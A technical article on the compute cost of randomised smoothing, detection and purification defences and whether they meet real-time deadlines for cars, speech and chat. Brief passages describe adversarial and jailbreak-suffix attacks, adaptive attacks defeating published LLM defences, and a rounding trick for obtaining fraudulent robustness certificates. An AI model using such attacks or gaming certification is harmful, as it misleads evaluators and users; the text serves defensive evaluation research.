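# The computational cost of randomised and detection-based adversarial defences, and whether they can run in real time

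## What these defences compute, and what a real-time deadline allows

An adversarial defence is a method for keeping a machine-learning model's answers correct when someone has deliberately altered the input to cause an error. Some defences change the model during training and add no computation afterwards. Randomised and detection-based defences add computation each time the model is used, because they run it many times on each input with random changes between runs, or clean the input before the model receives it. Every extra run takes time and electricity, and a car's camera system or a spoken assistant has only a fraction of a second to respond. Whether such a defence can run in real time depends on how much computation it adds, how much of that can run in parallel, and how soon the answer is needed.

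The *base model* is the model being protected, without the defence. A *forward pass* is one run of a model on one input, and is the unit we use to measure computation.

### Adversarial inputs and adaptive attackers

In the standard image example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) took a photograph that an image classifier recognised and shifted its pixel values by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can store. The picture looked the same to a person, but the classifier's answer changed from "panda" to "gibbon", according to *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019).

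Their explanation is that a classifier adds up many input values, each multiplied by a weight, so tiny changes to the values can add up to a large change in the sum. Suppose there are n values, the weights have average size m, and the attacker changes every value by a tiny amount ε in whichever direction pushes the sum the wrong way. The sum then moves by εmn. Since n is many thousands for a photograph, a very small ε is enough. Random noise of the same size pushes some terms up and others down, and its expected effect on the sum is zero. A model can therefore tolerate a fair amount of noise and still fail on a much smaller change designed by an attacker.

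Small edits to text also do damage, although words can't be changed by tiny fractions. *MSCR* (2025) describes an automated method that replaces a single word in a mathematics question. Nearly all of the twelve language models in its tests became less accurate, and their answers grew markedly longer, which used more computing time. Other attacks append a machine-chosen string to a request to get an answer that the model's developers trained it to refuse. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) showed that such strings can carry over from one model to others, and *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) found that only some of them work across many requests.

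How well a defence does against inputs like these depends heavily on whether they were designed to beat that defence, so a figure for protection means little unless it comes with a description of the attacker. Some tests count how many attacks from a fixed, known collection get through. Others use an *adaptive attacker*, who learns how the defence works and then designs an attack against it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) adapted general search methods to each of 12 published defences for language models, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For Spotlighting, a defence that marks the trusted part of a prompt with special delimiters, the attack success rate was as low as 1% on a benchmark's fixed attacks and above 95% under an adapted search.

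### Three families of costly defence, and the cheap alternative

The best-understood family votes over *noisy copies*, versions of the input that the defence alters at random and gives to the model separately. In randomised smoothing the noise is Gaussian. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026), in *RRISE*, set out the definition: for an input x, a base model f and noise ε of standard deviation σ, the probability of class k is

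p(k | x, σ) = P( f(x + ε) = k ),

and the smoothed classifier returns the class with the highest probability. Nobody can calculate these probabilities exactly for a neural network. The defence draws n noisy copies, runs the base model on each and counts the votes, which gives an estimate that improves slowly as n grows. In return the count can support a certified radius, a distance around the input within which the smoothed classifier's answer provably stays the same. The price for that guarantee in the original ImageNet experiments was up to 100,000 forward passes for one image.

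Detectors based on repeated tests use random copies to decide whether to trust the input at all. Such a detector alters the input slightly, runs the base model, and records how much the output changes. A single reading is unreliable because harmless inputs also give scattered results, so the detector takes many readings and compares them with what harmless inputs usually produce. If they differ by more than some threshold, it flags the input. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also raises the false-positive rate, the share of harmless inputs that the detector flags. More readings ease this trade-off, but each one requires at least one forward pass.

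Purification alters the input to remove a possible attack before the base model processes it. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) examined nine defences, most of them purifiers, that run an iterative procedure on each input. Some purifiers take one optimisation step and others as many as 40, and many need a second network to guide the purification, such as a generative model that has learnt what ordinary images look like. The nine defences took between 2 and 518 times as long to run as the base model alone.

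All of this competes with *static defences*, which are fixed after training and need one ordinary forward pass per input. Adversarial training is the main example. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on a loss with two equal parts, one for the clean input and one for the same input after an attack:

½ J(θ, x, y) + ½ J(θ, x + ε·sign(∇ₓJ), y),

where J is the training loss, θ the network's parameters and y the correct label. On handwritten digits the error rate under attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. That was a result against one simple attack, and the network's remaining mistakes were still confident ones (81.4% on average), so it should not pass for a measure of general safety. But the extra cost fell entirely in training. A costly defence therefore has to beat the best static model, and beating an undefended one proves little. Croce and colleagues found that none of their nine improved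 significantly on static defences.

### What the cost consists of

A defence that makes N forward passes per input costs approximately

C ≈ N·c + F,

where c is the cost of one pass and F is everything that happens once per input, such as counting the votes. Dividing by c gives the *overhead factor*, the cost of a defended decision relative to an undefended one. When F is small, the overhead factor is about N. For purification the unit needs some care, because an optimisation step also runs backwards through a network and a cleaning network may be much larger than the base model.

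*Latency*, the time from the arrival of an input to the answer, follows a different formula. If the hardware can process b passes together (batching, in the trade's term), then

L ≈ ⌈N/b⌉·t(b) + t_F,

where ⌈N/b⌉ is the number of rounds, t(b) is the time for one round of b passes, and t_F is the time for the fixed work. With b = 1 the passes run one after another and latency grows in step with N. With b = N everything happens in one round, although t(b) itself grows once the chip is full. The noisy copies in a vote do not depend on one another, so in principle a rich enough operator can run them all at once. A purifier that takes 40 steps cannot do this with its steps, since each starts from the result of the one before. Two defences with the same overhead factor can thus have very different latencies.

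The 100,000-pass certificate shows that a defence could have low latency and still require a lot of computation. Park and colleagues cite a time of about 110 seconds per image on a single RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, or 1.1 milliseconds per pass. At that rate, certifying 50,000 images would take more than 1,500 hours of GPU time. If an operator could divide the work perfectly among 1,000 such cards, each image would take 0.11 seconds, but the total computation would stay the same. Electricity and rental bills depend on that total, so they would not fall either.

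A car does not always have enough parallel computing capacity to do this. *MLPerf Automotive* (Shojaei, Djurdjevic and colleagues, 2025), which describes a benchmark for driving hardware, reports that automotive chips range from five trillion to a thousand trillion operations per second and draw from tens to hundreds of watts. The defence must also share the chip's parallel capacity with the rest of the driving software.

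Defences that need extra forward passes also reduce *throughput*, the number of inputs handled per second. A machine that manages 1,000 forward passes a second can serve 1,000 undefended inputs, or ten under a 100-pass vote. Operators raise throughput by collecting requests into large batches, but this makes some requests wait, so a tight latency limit can reduce throughput. StorageReview lists results for NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra platform in which the language model DeepSeek-R1 produced about 2.49 million tokens (word fragments) per second with no latency limit and 1.56 million under a server limit, a loss of about 38%. In the same results, another model, GPT-OSS-120B, lost no throughput under its own server limit.

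Average latency doesn't show how slow the slowest runs are, and those are the runs most likely to miss a deadline. In *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) recommend reporting the median, 95th and 99th percentile latencies, along with the *slack*, which is the deadline minus the completion time and is negative when the system misses the deadline. Defences that repeat passes are more exposed to occasional delays. If one pass in a thousand stalls, independently of the others, a decision that needs 100 passes will include at least one stall about 10% of the time. If the decision has to wait for every pass, a long enough stall will make it late.

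Attacks are another reason not to rely on average running time. Some systems use little computation on easy inputs and more on hard ones. Gu and colleagues point out that an attacker may steer inputs onto the path that uses more computation, which removes the savings. A defence that is fast on average may then miss its deadline when it is under attack, so the fair figure to plan with is its running time at the configured maximum.

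### How long three applications can wait

MLPerf Automotive is a usable reference for cameras on vehicles. Its organisers send single high-resolution images to two of their test models at 15 frames per second, and sets of six camera images to a third at 12 sets per second. They expect the hardware to finish before the next input arrives, which allows 67 and 83 milliseconds respectively. They judge latency at the 99.9th percentile, which still lets one frame in a thousand take longer, or about one every 67 seconds at 15 frames per second. Shojaei and colleagues chose the rates with current commercial hardware in mind, so the figures describe what suppliers can achieve and do not establish what safe driving requires.

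Gu and colleagues discuss an attack study, *Groundswell*, that adopts a stricter budget of 30 milliseconds for highly automated driving. They add that no universal deadline for perception exists, because the deadline depends on speed, sensor rate, braking distance and the design of the controller. In *Groundswell*, an ordinary object detector took 15.2 milliseconds from end to end before any attack. Running it twice in succession would take 30.4 milliseconds and miss the budget, so a defence that votes over several successive runs would miss it too.

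Live speech allows a delay of only a few hundred milliseconds. *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) puts the normal gap between speakers at 200 to 600 milliseconds, and recommends that an assistant stop within about 200 milliseconds when the user interrupts. *FLEXI* (2025) sets the limit for acceptable conversational latency at 400 milliseconds. Existing systems use most of that time before any defence is added. *Neither Silence nor Overlap Is Failure* (2026) measured a median response time of 260 milliseconds for the speech model Moshi and 310 milliseconds for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live at its lowest reasoning setting. A defence that doubled either time would exceed the 400-millisecond limit.

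It seems less certain how firm that limit is. On its high reasoning setting, Gemini waited a median of 0.74 seconds before replying, but it still did better than on its faster setting once the scoring accounted for what the speaker intended. Moshi, which ranked second on a simpler measure that favoured speed, fell to tenth. So a pause before a reply may be acceptable, but talking for an extra half-second after an interruption probably isn't.

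For a chat assistant, the usual measure is the time to the first token, roughly the first word. MLCommons (2026), the consortium behind the MLPerf benchmarks, requires a 99th-percentile time of at most 2.0 seconds for GPT-OSS-120B and 1.5 seconds for DeepSeek-R1 in its interactive tests. For an earlier round, NVIDIA describes limits of 450 milliseconds for the smaller Llama 2 70B and 6 seconds for the much larger Llama 3.1 405B. These are benchmark rules, and users may well be more or less patient.

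Even the looser limits rule out defences that generate several complete answers and compare them before releasing anything. MLCommons uses a test set whose answers average 1,250 tokens and allows up to 15 milliseconds per token after the first, so at that pace a full answer takes about 19 seconds. Such a defence would delay the first word by that long, even if it generated all the answers in parallel. A check on the prompt alone could finish before the first word is due.

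### A worked example

A camera that delivers 30 frames per second leaves 33 milliseconds between frames. A forward pass of the base model might take 5 milliseconds, which is realistic, since Park and colleagues give "several milliseconds" as typical for a large colour image on modern hardware. At that speed, six passes run one after another take 30 milliseconds. That leaves 3 milliseconds for reading the sensor, preparing the image, tracking objects and deciding whether to brake, which in practice is not enough. If those stages need 15 milliseconds, the defence has time for three passes.

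A vote over 100 copies, run the same way, takes half a second, or 15 frames. Fifteen chips could keep up with the camera if each processed every fifteenth frame, but each result would still arrive half a second after its frame, and a car at 72 kilometres per hour covers ten metres in that time. Splitting each frame's copies among the chips would reduce this latency. Each chip would then run up to seven passes, taking 35 milliseconds. That is slightly longer than one frame interval, even before adding the time to send the image out and collect the votes.

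### What randomness costs the attacker

Randomised defences also increase the attacker's computation. Many attacks change an input in small steps and check after each one whether the model is closer to the wrong answer. Against a randomised defence, a single check is uninformative because the same input gives a different result on the next run. The attacker has to average over repeated runs, a technique called expectation over transformation, and each run includes the full overhead of the defence. For example, a 100-step attack on an undefended model needs about 100 passes through the model. If each step averages over 20 runs and the defence makes 50 passes per run, the attack needs about 100,000 passes.

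A proper evaluation needs the same 100,000 passes for every test image. A thousand images would therefore need 100 million passes, which would take about 28 hours at 1 millisecond each, not counting the backward computations that most attacks use. Researchers with less time run weaker attacks, which make a defence look more robust than it is. Croce and colleagues list the running time and randomness of such defences among the obstacles to accurate evaluation. When they tested nine defences with more suitable attacks, all nine were less robust than their original papers had reported.

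The extra computation may offer some protection against an attacker who has little money or who must query a live service and pay for each attempt. Nasr and colleagues do not count this as real security, arguing that a defence that a cluster of GPUs can break in 24 hours lacks the kind of hardness that protects a cipher. An attacker who finds a reusable change, such as a string that works on many requests, also needs to search only once, while the defender must run the extra computation on every input, including harmless ones. By contrast, a certified radius holds for any change to the input within the stated distance, however much computing went into finding it.

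## How many noisy copies randomised smoothing needs

Randomised smoothing often needs fewer than a hundred noisy copies to return the class that wins the vote, but it needs thousands to certify a large radius. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) wrote a separate procedure for each task, PREDICT for the class alone and CERTIFY for the class with a radius.

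### PREDICT: returning a class

PREDICT takes a noise level σ, a number of copies n and an error level α, which is the highest acceptable probability of returning a class that differs from the smoothed classifier's true answer. The procedure has four steps.

1. Draw n noisy copies of the input and run the base model on each.
2. Count the votes for the most common class (n_A) and for the runner-up (n_B).
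3. Calculate how often a fair coin, tossed n_A + n_B times, would give a split at least this uneven. This is a two-sided binomial test, and the result is its p-value.
4. If the p-value is at most α, return the most common class. Otherwise abstain.

If all n copies agree, the p-value is 2·(½)ⁿ, which drops below 0.001 at n = 11. Eleven unanimous copies are therefore enough at that error level. When two classes split the vote and the winner has a share s, a normal approximation gives

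n ≈ (3.29 / (2s − 1))²,

where 3.29 is the number of standard deviations that matches a two-sided error of 0.001. That comes to about 70 copies if 70% agree and about 1,100 if 55% agree. These are shares of the votes actually counted. If the true probability is 70%, a sample of 70 copies will fall short about half the time, and it takes about 125 copies to get an answer nine times out of ten.

On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues ran PREDICT with σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001. With 100 copies, it took 0.15 seconds per image, abstained on 12% of images and classified 65% correctly. With 10,000 copies, it took 15 seconds per image, abstained on 1% and classified 69% correctly. A hundred times as much computation therefore raised accuracy by four percentage points. The smoothed classifier would have misclassified most of the images on which the 100-copy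 vote abstained.

### CERTIFY: proving a radius

CERTIFY has to estimate how probable the winning class is, which is harder than finding out which class wins.

1. Draw a small sample of noisy copies (100 in the original experiments) and pick the most common class.
2. Draw a fresh, much larger sample of n copies (100,000 in the original experiments) and count the votes k for that class.
3. From k and n, calculate a lower bound on p_A, the true probability of the class under noise.
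4. If the lower bound exceeds ½, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(lower bound). Otherwise abstain.

The fresh sample matters because the class with the most votes in a sample often has a slightly larger share of them than its true probability. A bound calculated from the same votes would therefore be too high.

For the lower bound, the procedure uses the Clopper-Pearson method, which finds the probability p that solves

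P( Binomial(n, p) ≥ k ) = α.

For example, with 80 votes out of 100 and α = 0.001, the bound is about 0.65. If the true probability were lower, 80 or more votes out of 100 would occur less than 0.1% of the time.

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. To see why it gives a radius, suppose that an attacker moves the input by δ. The whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it. For a given p_A, the worst possible base model has a straight boundary at right angles to the move, and the probability of the top class then falls to

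Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ ).

This stays above ½ as long as the move's length, ‖δ‖, is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). The length is the Euclidean (ℓ₂) distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed from p_A alone, so a better formula can't replace the noisy copies unless it uses more information about the base model.

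More noise increases the certified radius without extra copies, but it lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, the smoothed classifier was right on 67% of images at σ = 0.25, 57% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1. The base model must also have learnt to classify noisy images. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, ran the standard procedure at σ = 0.5 with 100,000 copies. It returned correct, certified answers for 56.5% of ImageNet images when the base model had been trained on noisy images, and for 0.4% when it had not. More copies cannot fix this, because the untrained model's predictions really do differ from copy to copy.

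CERTIFY also abstains in some cases where PREDICT would answer. PREDICT compares only the top two classes, so it would return a class with 40 votes out of 100 if the runner-up had 10. CERTIFY would abstain, because it requires the lower bound on the top class's probability to be above one half.

### The ceiling on the radius

Even if every copy agrees, n copies can prove only a limited radius. With k = n, the equation for the lower bound becomes pⁿ = α, so the bound is α^(1/n) and the largest possible radius is

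R_max = σΦ⁻¹( α^(1/n) ).

The table gives this ceiling at α = 0.001, and the radius for an input when 80% of its copies receive the same label. The times assume 1.1 milliseconds per copy, the average in the original ImageNet certificates.

| Copies | Lower bound if all agree | Radius if all agree | Radius if 80% agree | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.5σ | 0.4σ | 0.11 s |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.5σ | 0.70σ | 1.1 s |
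| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.2σ | 0.80σ | 11 s |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.8σ | 0.83σ | 110 s |

*Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) gives the last ceiling more precisely, as 3.8115 for σ = 1. Solved for the number of copies, the formula gives 40 unanimous copies for a radius of 1σ, about 300 for 2σ, about 5,100 for 3σ and about 218,000 for 4σ.

Published results show the effect of this ceiling on the certified radius. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that are classified correctly with at least the stated radius. On CIFAR-10, a set of very small colour pictures in ten classes, the original classifier with σ = 0.25 had a certified accuracy of 25% at a radius of 0.75 and zero at a radius of 1. With 100,000 copies, the ceiling at that noise level is 0.95, so no image could have reached 1, however stable its classification was.

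For the input with 80% agreement, unlimited sampling would give a certified radius of 0.84σ. A thousand copies are enough to certify most of that, and going from 10,000 to 100,000 adds only 0.03σ. Very large samples mainly benefit inputs on which nearly all copies agree, which is one reason to adapt the sample size to each input.

Reducing the error rate α from one in a thousand to one in a million doubles the copies needed for the same ceiling, because the ceiling depends on α only through ln(1/α)/n. For a unanimous vote under PREDICT, the number rises from 11 to 21. *LipNeXt* (2026), which develops a deterministic alternative to smoothing, argues that even a 0.1% error rate is unsuitable where guarantees must be absolute, and that reducing it would take significantly more copies, but the increase is small relative to the reduction in error.

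The chance of error never reaches zero. At 30 frames per second, α = 0.001 allows up to 108 wrong answers an hour, where a wrong answer is one that differs from the smoothed classifier's. That is a worst case. In the ImageNet test of PREDICT, the share of wrong answers rounded to zero, even with only 100 noisy copies.

### Measured times

The 110-second ImageNet certificate came from Cohen and colleagues, who needed 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 with the same card. Lin and colleagues repeated the standard procedure on an A100 data-centre card, a Jetson Orin Nano (a small board for robots and other embedded uses) and a Raspberry Pi 4 (a small, cheap hobby computer). In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) used an RTX 4090 to time a modern variant in which a second network removes the noise from each copy before the base model classifies it.

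| Source | Hardware | Data and base model | Copies | Time per input | Time per copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | RTX 2080 Ti | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 100,000 | 110 s | 1.1 ms |
| Cohen and colleagues | RTX 2080 Ti | CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 100,000 | 15 s | 0.15 ms |
| Lin and colleagues | A100 | ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 100,000 | 123.5 s | 1.2 ms |
| Lin and colleagues | A100 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 100,000 | 9.8 s | 0.10 ms |
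| Sun and colleagues | RTX 4090 | CIFAR-10, denoiser and ViT | 10,000 | 14.1 s | 1.4 ms |
| Lin and colleagues | Jetson Orin Nano | CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 100,000 | 91.8 s | 0.92 ms |
| Lin and colleagues | Raspberry Pi 4 | CIFAR-10, SqueezeNet | 100,000 | 690.9 s | 6.9 ms |

Faster hardware has reduced running times less than its speed would suggest, because researchers have also moved to larger base models. With the same ResNet-110 network, the time on CIFAR-10 fell from 15 to 9.8 seconds, but on ImageNet a larger network cancelled the speedup. In the variant by Sun and colleagues, each copy passes through a denoiser with 50 million parameters and a classifier with 87 million, so a CIFAR-10 picture takes longer per copy than a full-size photograph did in 2019.

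*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) reports that the original method takes 27.09 seconds per ImageNet image on four V100 cards. This is about 108 card-seconds, almost the same as the original figure of 110.

A 2026 card would presumably be faster than these, but it would have to be about 3,700 times as fast as the A100 to finish the ImageNet certificate in 33 milliseconds. Regression models, which predict a number instead of a class, have the same problem. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) reports 5 to 10 seconds per certificate on an A100 with only 10,000 copies, with most of that time spent on sampling.

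Some methods for improving the certificates need more computation. Sun and colleagues use one smoothed vote to choose a noise level for each input and a second to classify it, which raises their time from 14.07 to 22.58 seconds. Multiscale, an earlier method that tries several noise levels in turn, averaged 20.21 seconds in their test but took 42.21 when an input needed all three rounds, so its average is a poor guide to whether it would meet a deadline.

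The computation required also limits how well researchers can test these defences. Certifying all 50,000 images in ImageNet's usual test set would take 1,500 GPU-hours by Park and colleagues' calculation, so Cohen and colleagues used 500 images. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) also uses 500 ImageNet images, with 10,000 copies of each, and *LipNeXt* notes that most evaluations have used 1,000 images or fewer. With 500 images, a certified accuracy of 49% has a margin of error of about four percentage points, larger than many of the differences between published methods.

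### What one video frame allows

A camera running at 30 frames per second leaves 33 milliseconds between frames, which is enough for about 30 copies at 1.1 milliseconds each. The measured time for PREDICT works out to 1.5 milliseconds per copy, which would allow only 22. Both estimates assume that the defence can use the whole interval and that small batches run as efficiently as large ones.

With 30 copies and two competing classes, PREDICT returns an answer if at least 25 copies agree. CERTIFY could prove a radius of at most 0.8σ if it used all 30 copies for the proof, but it has to use some of them to choose the class. If it used 10 for that, it could prove at most 0.55σ with the other 20.

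At σ = 0.25, a radius of 0.8σ is 0.2. That covers changing a single pixel value by 51 steps (out of 255), or a thousand values by between one and two steps each. The panda attack changed every value in the image by about one step. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the length of that change is about 1.5, more than seven times the radius. Even 100,000 copies can't certify that distance at σ = 0.25, but they can at σ = 0.5, where the original ImageNet classifier was certified to that distance on 29% of the test images.

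PREDICT is fast only in comparison with CERTIFY. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls the time needed for both prediction and certification the main weakness of randomised smoothing in real applications. The 100-copy vote takes 0.15 seconds, which is longer than four frames.

### Which deployments need a certificate for each input

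Smoothing protects an image whether or not anyone runs CERTIFY, which only measures the protection. Suppose the smoothed classifier's answer is constant within a distance of 0.5 around a clean image. If an attacker alters the image by less than that, PREDICT will return the same class or abstain, with probability at least 1 − α, even if nobody has calculated the radius. A system that needs only this protection can run the vote on live inputs and compute certificates only in offline tests. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022) also separate "prediction" from "certification" in *Robust and Accurate*.

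A live certificate describes one specific input. If its radius is larger than any change the attacker could have made, the smoothed classifier would have given the same answer for the clean image. The certificate is worth computing when someone can act on the result. For example, a hospital could send scans with a small radius to a second doctor, and a two-minute wait would often be acceptable.

Lin and colleagues argue that edge devices, robots and autonomous vehicles also need certificates at the point of use, to support real-time operation and meet assurance requirements. This seems less convincing for vehicles, unless the car has a safe response to a small radius and small radii are rare. In the original ImageNet results at σ = 0.25, the classifier was right on 67% of images but certified a radius of 0.5 on only 49%, so at least 18% of images had a correct answer but a radius below 0.5.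 The rate may be different for road scenes, but a car that braked on anything close to 18% of images would be unusable.

Certifying images offline is practical. At 15 seconds each, the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images take about 42 hours on one card, and Cohen and colleagues certified all of them. The result describes a population, for example "49% of images like these are classified correctly, and no change shorter than 0.5 can alter the answer". The operator can't tell from it which live inputs belong to the 49%, and it may not hold if the live inputs look different from the test set.

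Certificates on a known test set are also open to fraud. A computer rounds the sum of a pixel value and its noise, and the rounding leaves traces of the original value. Voráček and Hein used these traces to build a classifier that recognises noisy copies of stored test images and votes almost unanimously on them. In a two-class task, it obtained certificates with a radius of 3 for all 1,000 CIFAR-10 images tested, although each had an adversarial version within a distance of 1. They warn that a company that knew the test images could deceive a certification agency this way. Their corrected procedure prevents the trick and adds almost no computation for images. On the ordinary classifiers they tested, it gave nearly the same certificates as the standard procedure, so deliberate abuse seems a greater danger than accidental error.

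A system that runs only the vote must also plan for abstentions. The certified radius applies to the smoothed classifier, and a vote over a few noisy copies is easier to disrupt. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can stay just inside the radius and still push the vote so close to a tie that PREDICT abstains most of the time.

A 100-copy vote between two classes returns an answer only if one class gets at least 67 votes. To get them nine times out of ten, the class needs a probability of about 0.725 after the attack. With the worst-case base model, this holds only up to a distance 0.6σ shorter than the smoothed classifier's radius. An 11-copy vote must be unanimous, so for the same reliability the class needs a probability of about 0.99, and the distance is 2.3σ shorter than the radius. For an input with 80% agreement, the radius is only 0.84σ. The 100-copy vote then answers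 reliably against changes of up to about 0.24σ, while the 11-copy vote abstains on most runs even without an attack.

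## Stopping the sampling early

CERTIFY uses 100,000 copies of every input, although many inputs need far fewer. A radius of 2σ requires 97.7% of copies to agree, so if only 60 of the first 100 do, further sampling is very unlikely to prove that radius. If all 100 agree, they already prove a radius of 1.5σ. Researchers have tried four ways to avoid the unnecessary passes, none of which needs a new base model. How much they save depends less on the algorithm than on whether the user wants the largest provable radius or only needs to know whether one particular radius can be proved.

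### A smaller fixed sample

The simplest saving is to run CERTIFY with a smaller n. Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024), in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, derived a formula for the radius that remains. The top class's share of the votes varies around its true probability p_A with a standard deviation of √(p_A(1 − p_A)/n). The lower bound lies about z_α of these standard deviations below p_A, where z_α is 3.09 for α = 0.001. The expected radius is therefore

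R ≈ σΦ⁻¹( p_A − z_α√(p_A(1 − p_A)/n) ).

For p_A = 0.9, this gives a radius of 1.27σ with 100,000 copies, 1.23σ with 10,000, 1.13σ with 1,000 and 0.87σ with 100. The radius with 1,000 copies is therefore 89% of the radius with 100,000. Across CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Seferis and colleagues report that using 10 to 100 times fewer copies commonly reduces the radius by about 20%.

Inputs whose copies vote almost unanimously lose more of their radius. At p_A = 0.999, going from 100,000 copies to 1,000 reduces the radius from about 3.0σ to 2.4σ. The formula predicts 2.6σ, which is above the maximum of 2.5σ possible with 1,000 copies. The formula assumes the vote share follows a bell curve, which is a poor approximation when only about one copy in a thousand disagrees.

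An operator can also use the formula to decide when to give up. If 900 of 1,000 copies agree, this proves a radius of 1.13σ, and unlimited sampling would prove about 1.28σ. More copies would probably be wasted if the requirement is 1.5σ, but they might help if it is 1.2σ.

Seferis and colleagues focus mainly on acceptance tests, in which a developer certifies many sample scenes and repeats the work after each update to the network. At 1.1 milliseconds per copy, certifying 10,000 scenes takes about 306 hours with 100,000 copies per scene and about 3 hours with 1,000. On a live camera, however, each certificate would still take 33 frames to compute, even with 1,000 copies.

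### A sample size for each input

Using a smaller fixed sample reduces the certified radius much more for some inputs than for others. *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) lets the user set the largest acceptable loss of radius relative to a full sample. The method then chooses the number of noisy copies for each input.

1. Before any input arrives, build a table that lists, for each value of p_A, the smallest sample that keeps the loss within the limit.
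2. Run a small pilot sample on the input and calculate a two-sided confidence interval for p_A.
3. Look up both ends of the interval and take the larger sample size.
4. Draw the copies still missing and calculate the radius from all the votes.

The table depends on the noise level, the error rate, the full sample size and the acceptable loss, but not on the network or the data, so it works for any base model. On ImageNet with σ = 1, a limit of 0.05 reduced the certification time from 962 to 250 minutes. The average certified radius was 0.958, compared with 0.917 for a smaller fixed sample under the same conditions.

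With these settings and a full sample of 100,000, the table would list roughly 6,000 copies for p_A = 0.9, 17,000 for 0.99 and 82,000 for an input on which every copy agrees. For p_A = 0.51 it would list none, because even the full sample proves a radius of less than 0.05. The inputs that are easiest to classify therefore take the longest. Whenever the pilot is unanimous, p_A could be 1, so every such input gets 82,000 copies.

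Unlike CERTIFY, this method reuses the votes that chose the class when it calculates the bound. This weakens the guarantee, but probably only slightly, because the pilot is a small part of most final samples. Drawing fresh copies after the pilot would remove the effect with little extra computation.

### Testing one radius in stages

Often the user only needs to know whether the radius reaches some value r, such as the largest change an attacker could make. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2021) presents a staged procedure for this narrower question. It chooses a class as CERTIFY does, then draws a fresh sample of 100 copies, followed if necessary by samples of 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000. After each stage, it does one of three things.

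- If the lower bound on p_A is high enough for a radius of r, it returns the class.
- If the upper bound on p_A is too low for a radius of r, it abstains.
- Otherwise it moves to the next stage, or abstains if there is none.

Each stage is another chance to issue a false certificate, so the procedure divides its error budget, α, equally among the stages (the Bonferroni correction). With α = 0.001 and four stages, each stage uses 0.00025, and the total chance of a false certificate is at most their sum, 0.001. The procedure divides a second budget, β, among the first three stages to limit the chance of giving up too soon, which loses an available certificate but never creates a false one.

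The last stage has 120,000 copies because, with an error rate one quarter as large, it takes 20% more copies to keep the maximum radius the same.

For example, suppose r = σ, which requires p_A to be at least 84.1%, and β is also 0.001. In the first stage, the procedure certifies the input if at least 96 of the 100 copies agree and stops without certifying it if 70 or fewer do. If 71 to 95 agree, the input goes to the second stage. A single test with the whole error budget would need 95 votes, so splitting the budget raises the first-stage threshold by one vote.

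The table shows the stage at which sampling stopped for CIFAR-10 images, with σ = 0.25 and single networks. "Consistency" is a training method that rewards a network for giving the same answer on different noisy copies of an image.

| Target radius | Training | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Reduction in copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Ordinary noise | 75.4% | 16.0% | 5.6% | 3.0% | 20-fold |
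| 0.25 | Consistency | 84.8% | 10.8% | 2.6% | 1.8% | 34-fold |
| 0.75 | Ordinary noise | 48.8% | 11.6% | 29.4% | 10.2% | 5.9-fold |
| 0.75 | Consistency | 32.4% | 8.2% | 49.4% | 10.0% | 5.3-fold |

The saving is much smaller at a radius of 0.75, which is 3σ, because 1,000 copies are only enough to certify a radius of up to 2.5σ. The first two stages can therefore only reject inputs, and every certificate needs at least the third stage.

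The largest reduction in sampling that Horváth and colleagues report is 55-fold, for an ensemble of ten networks that average their outputs on each copy, at a target radius of 0.25. Running time fell further, by a factor of 67, because the ensemble skipped its last five networks whenever the first five agreed. Both figures are relative to running the full ensemble on 100,000 copies. CERTIFY takes about a tenth of that time for a single network, so the ensemble with early stopping was nearly seven times as fast.

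Ensembles help because their answers vary less from one noisy copy to the next. In one example, replacing a single network with 50 raised the expected radius by 191%, while running the single network on 50 times as many copies raised it by only 28%. It may therefore be better to use extra passes to run an ensemble than to test more noisy copies.

### Intervals that stay valid at every stop

A more flexible procedure would update the bound after every copy and stop as soon as it was high enough to certify r. This is invalid with an ordinary confidence interval, whose error rate holds only if the bound is checked once, at a sample size chosen beforehand. The running share of votes drifts above and below p_A, so each extra check is another chance to stop when the share is high by accident. By the law of the iterated logarithm, this drift, measured in standard errors, eventually exceeds any fixed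 limit, though it may take a very large number of copies. If p_A is only slightly too low for r, an operator who kept sampling would almost certainly obtain a false certificate.

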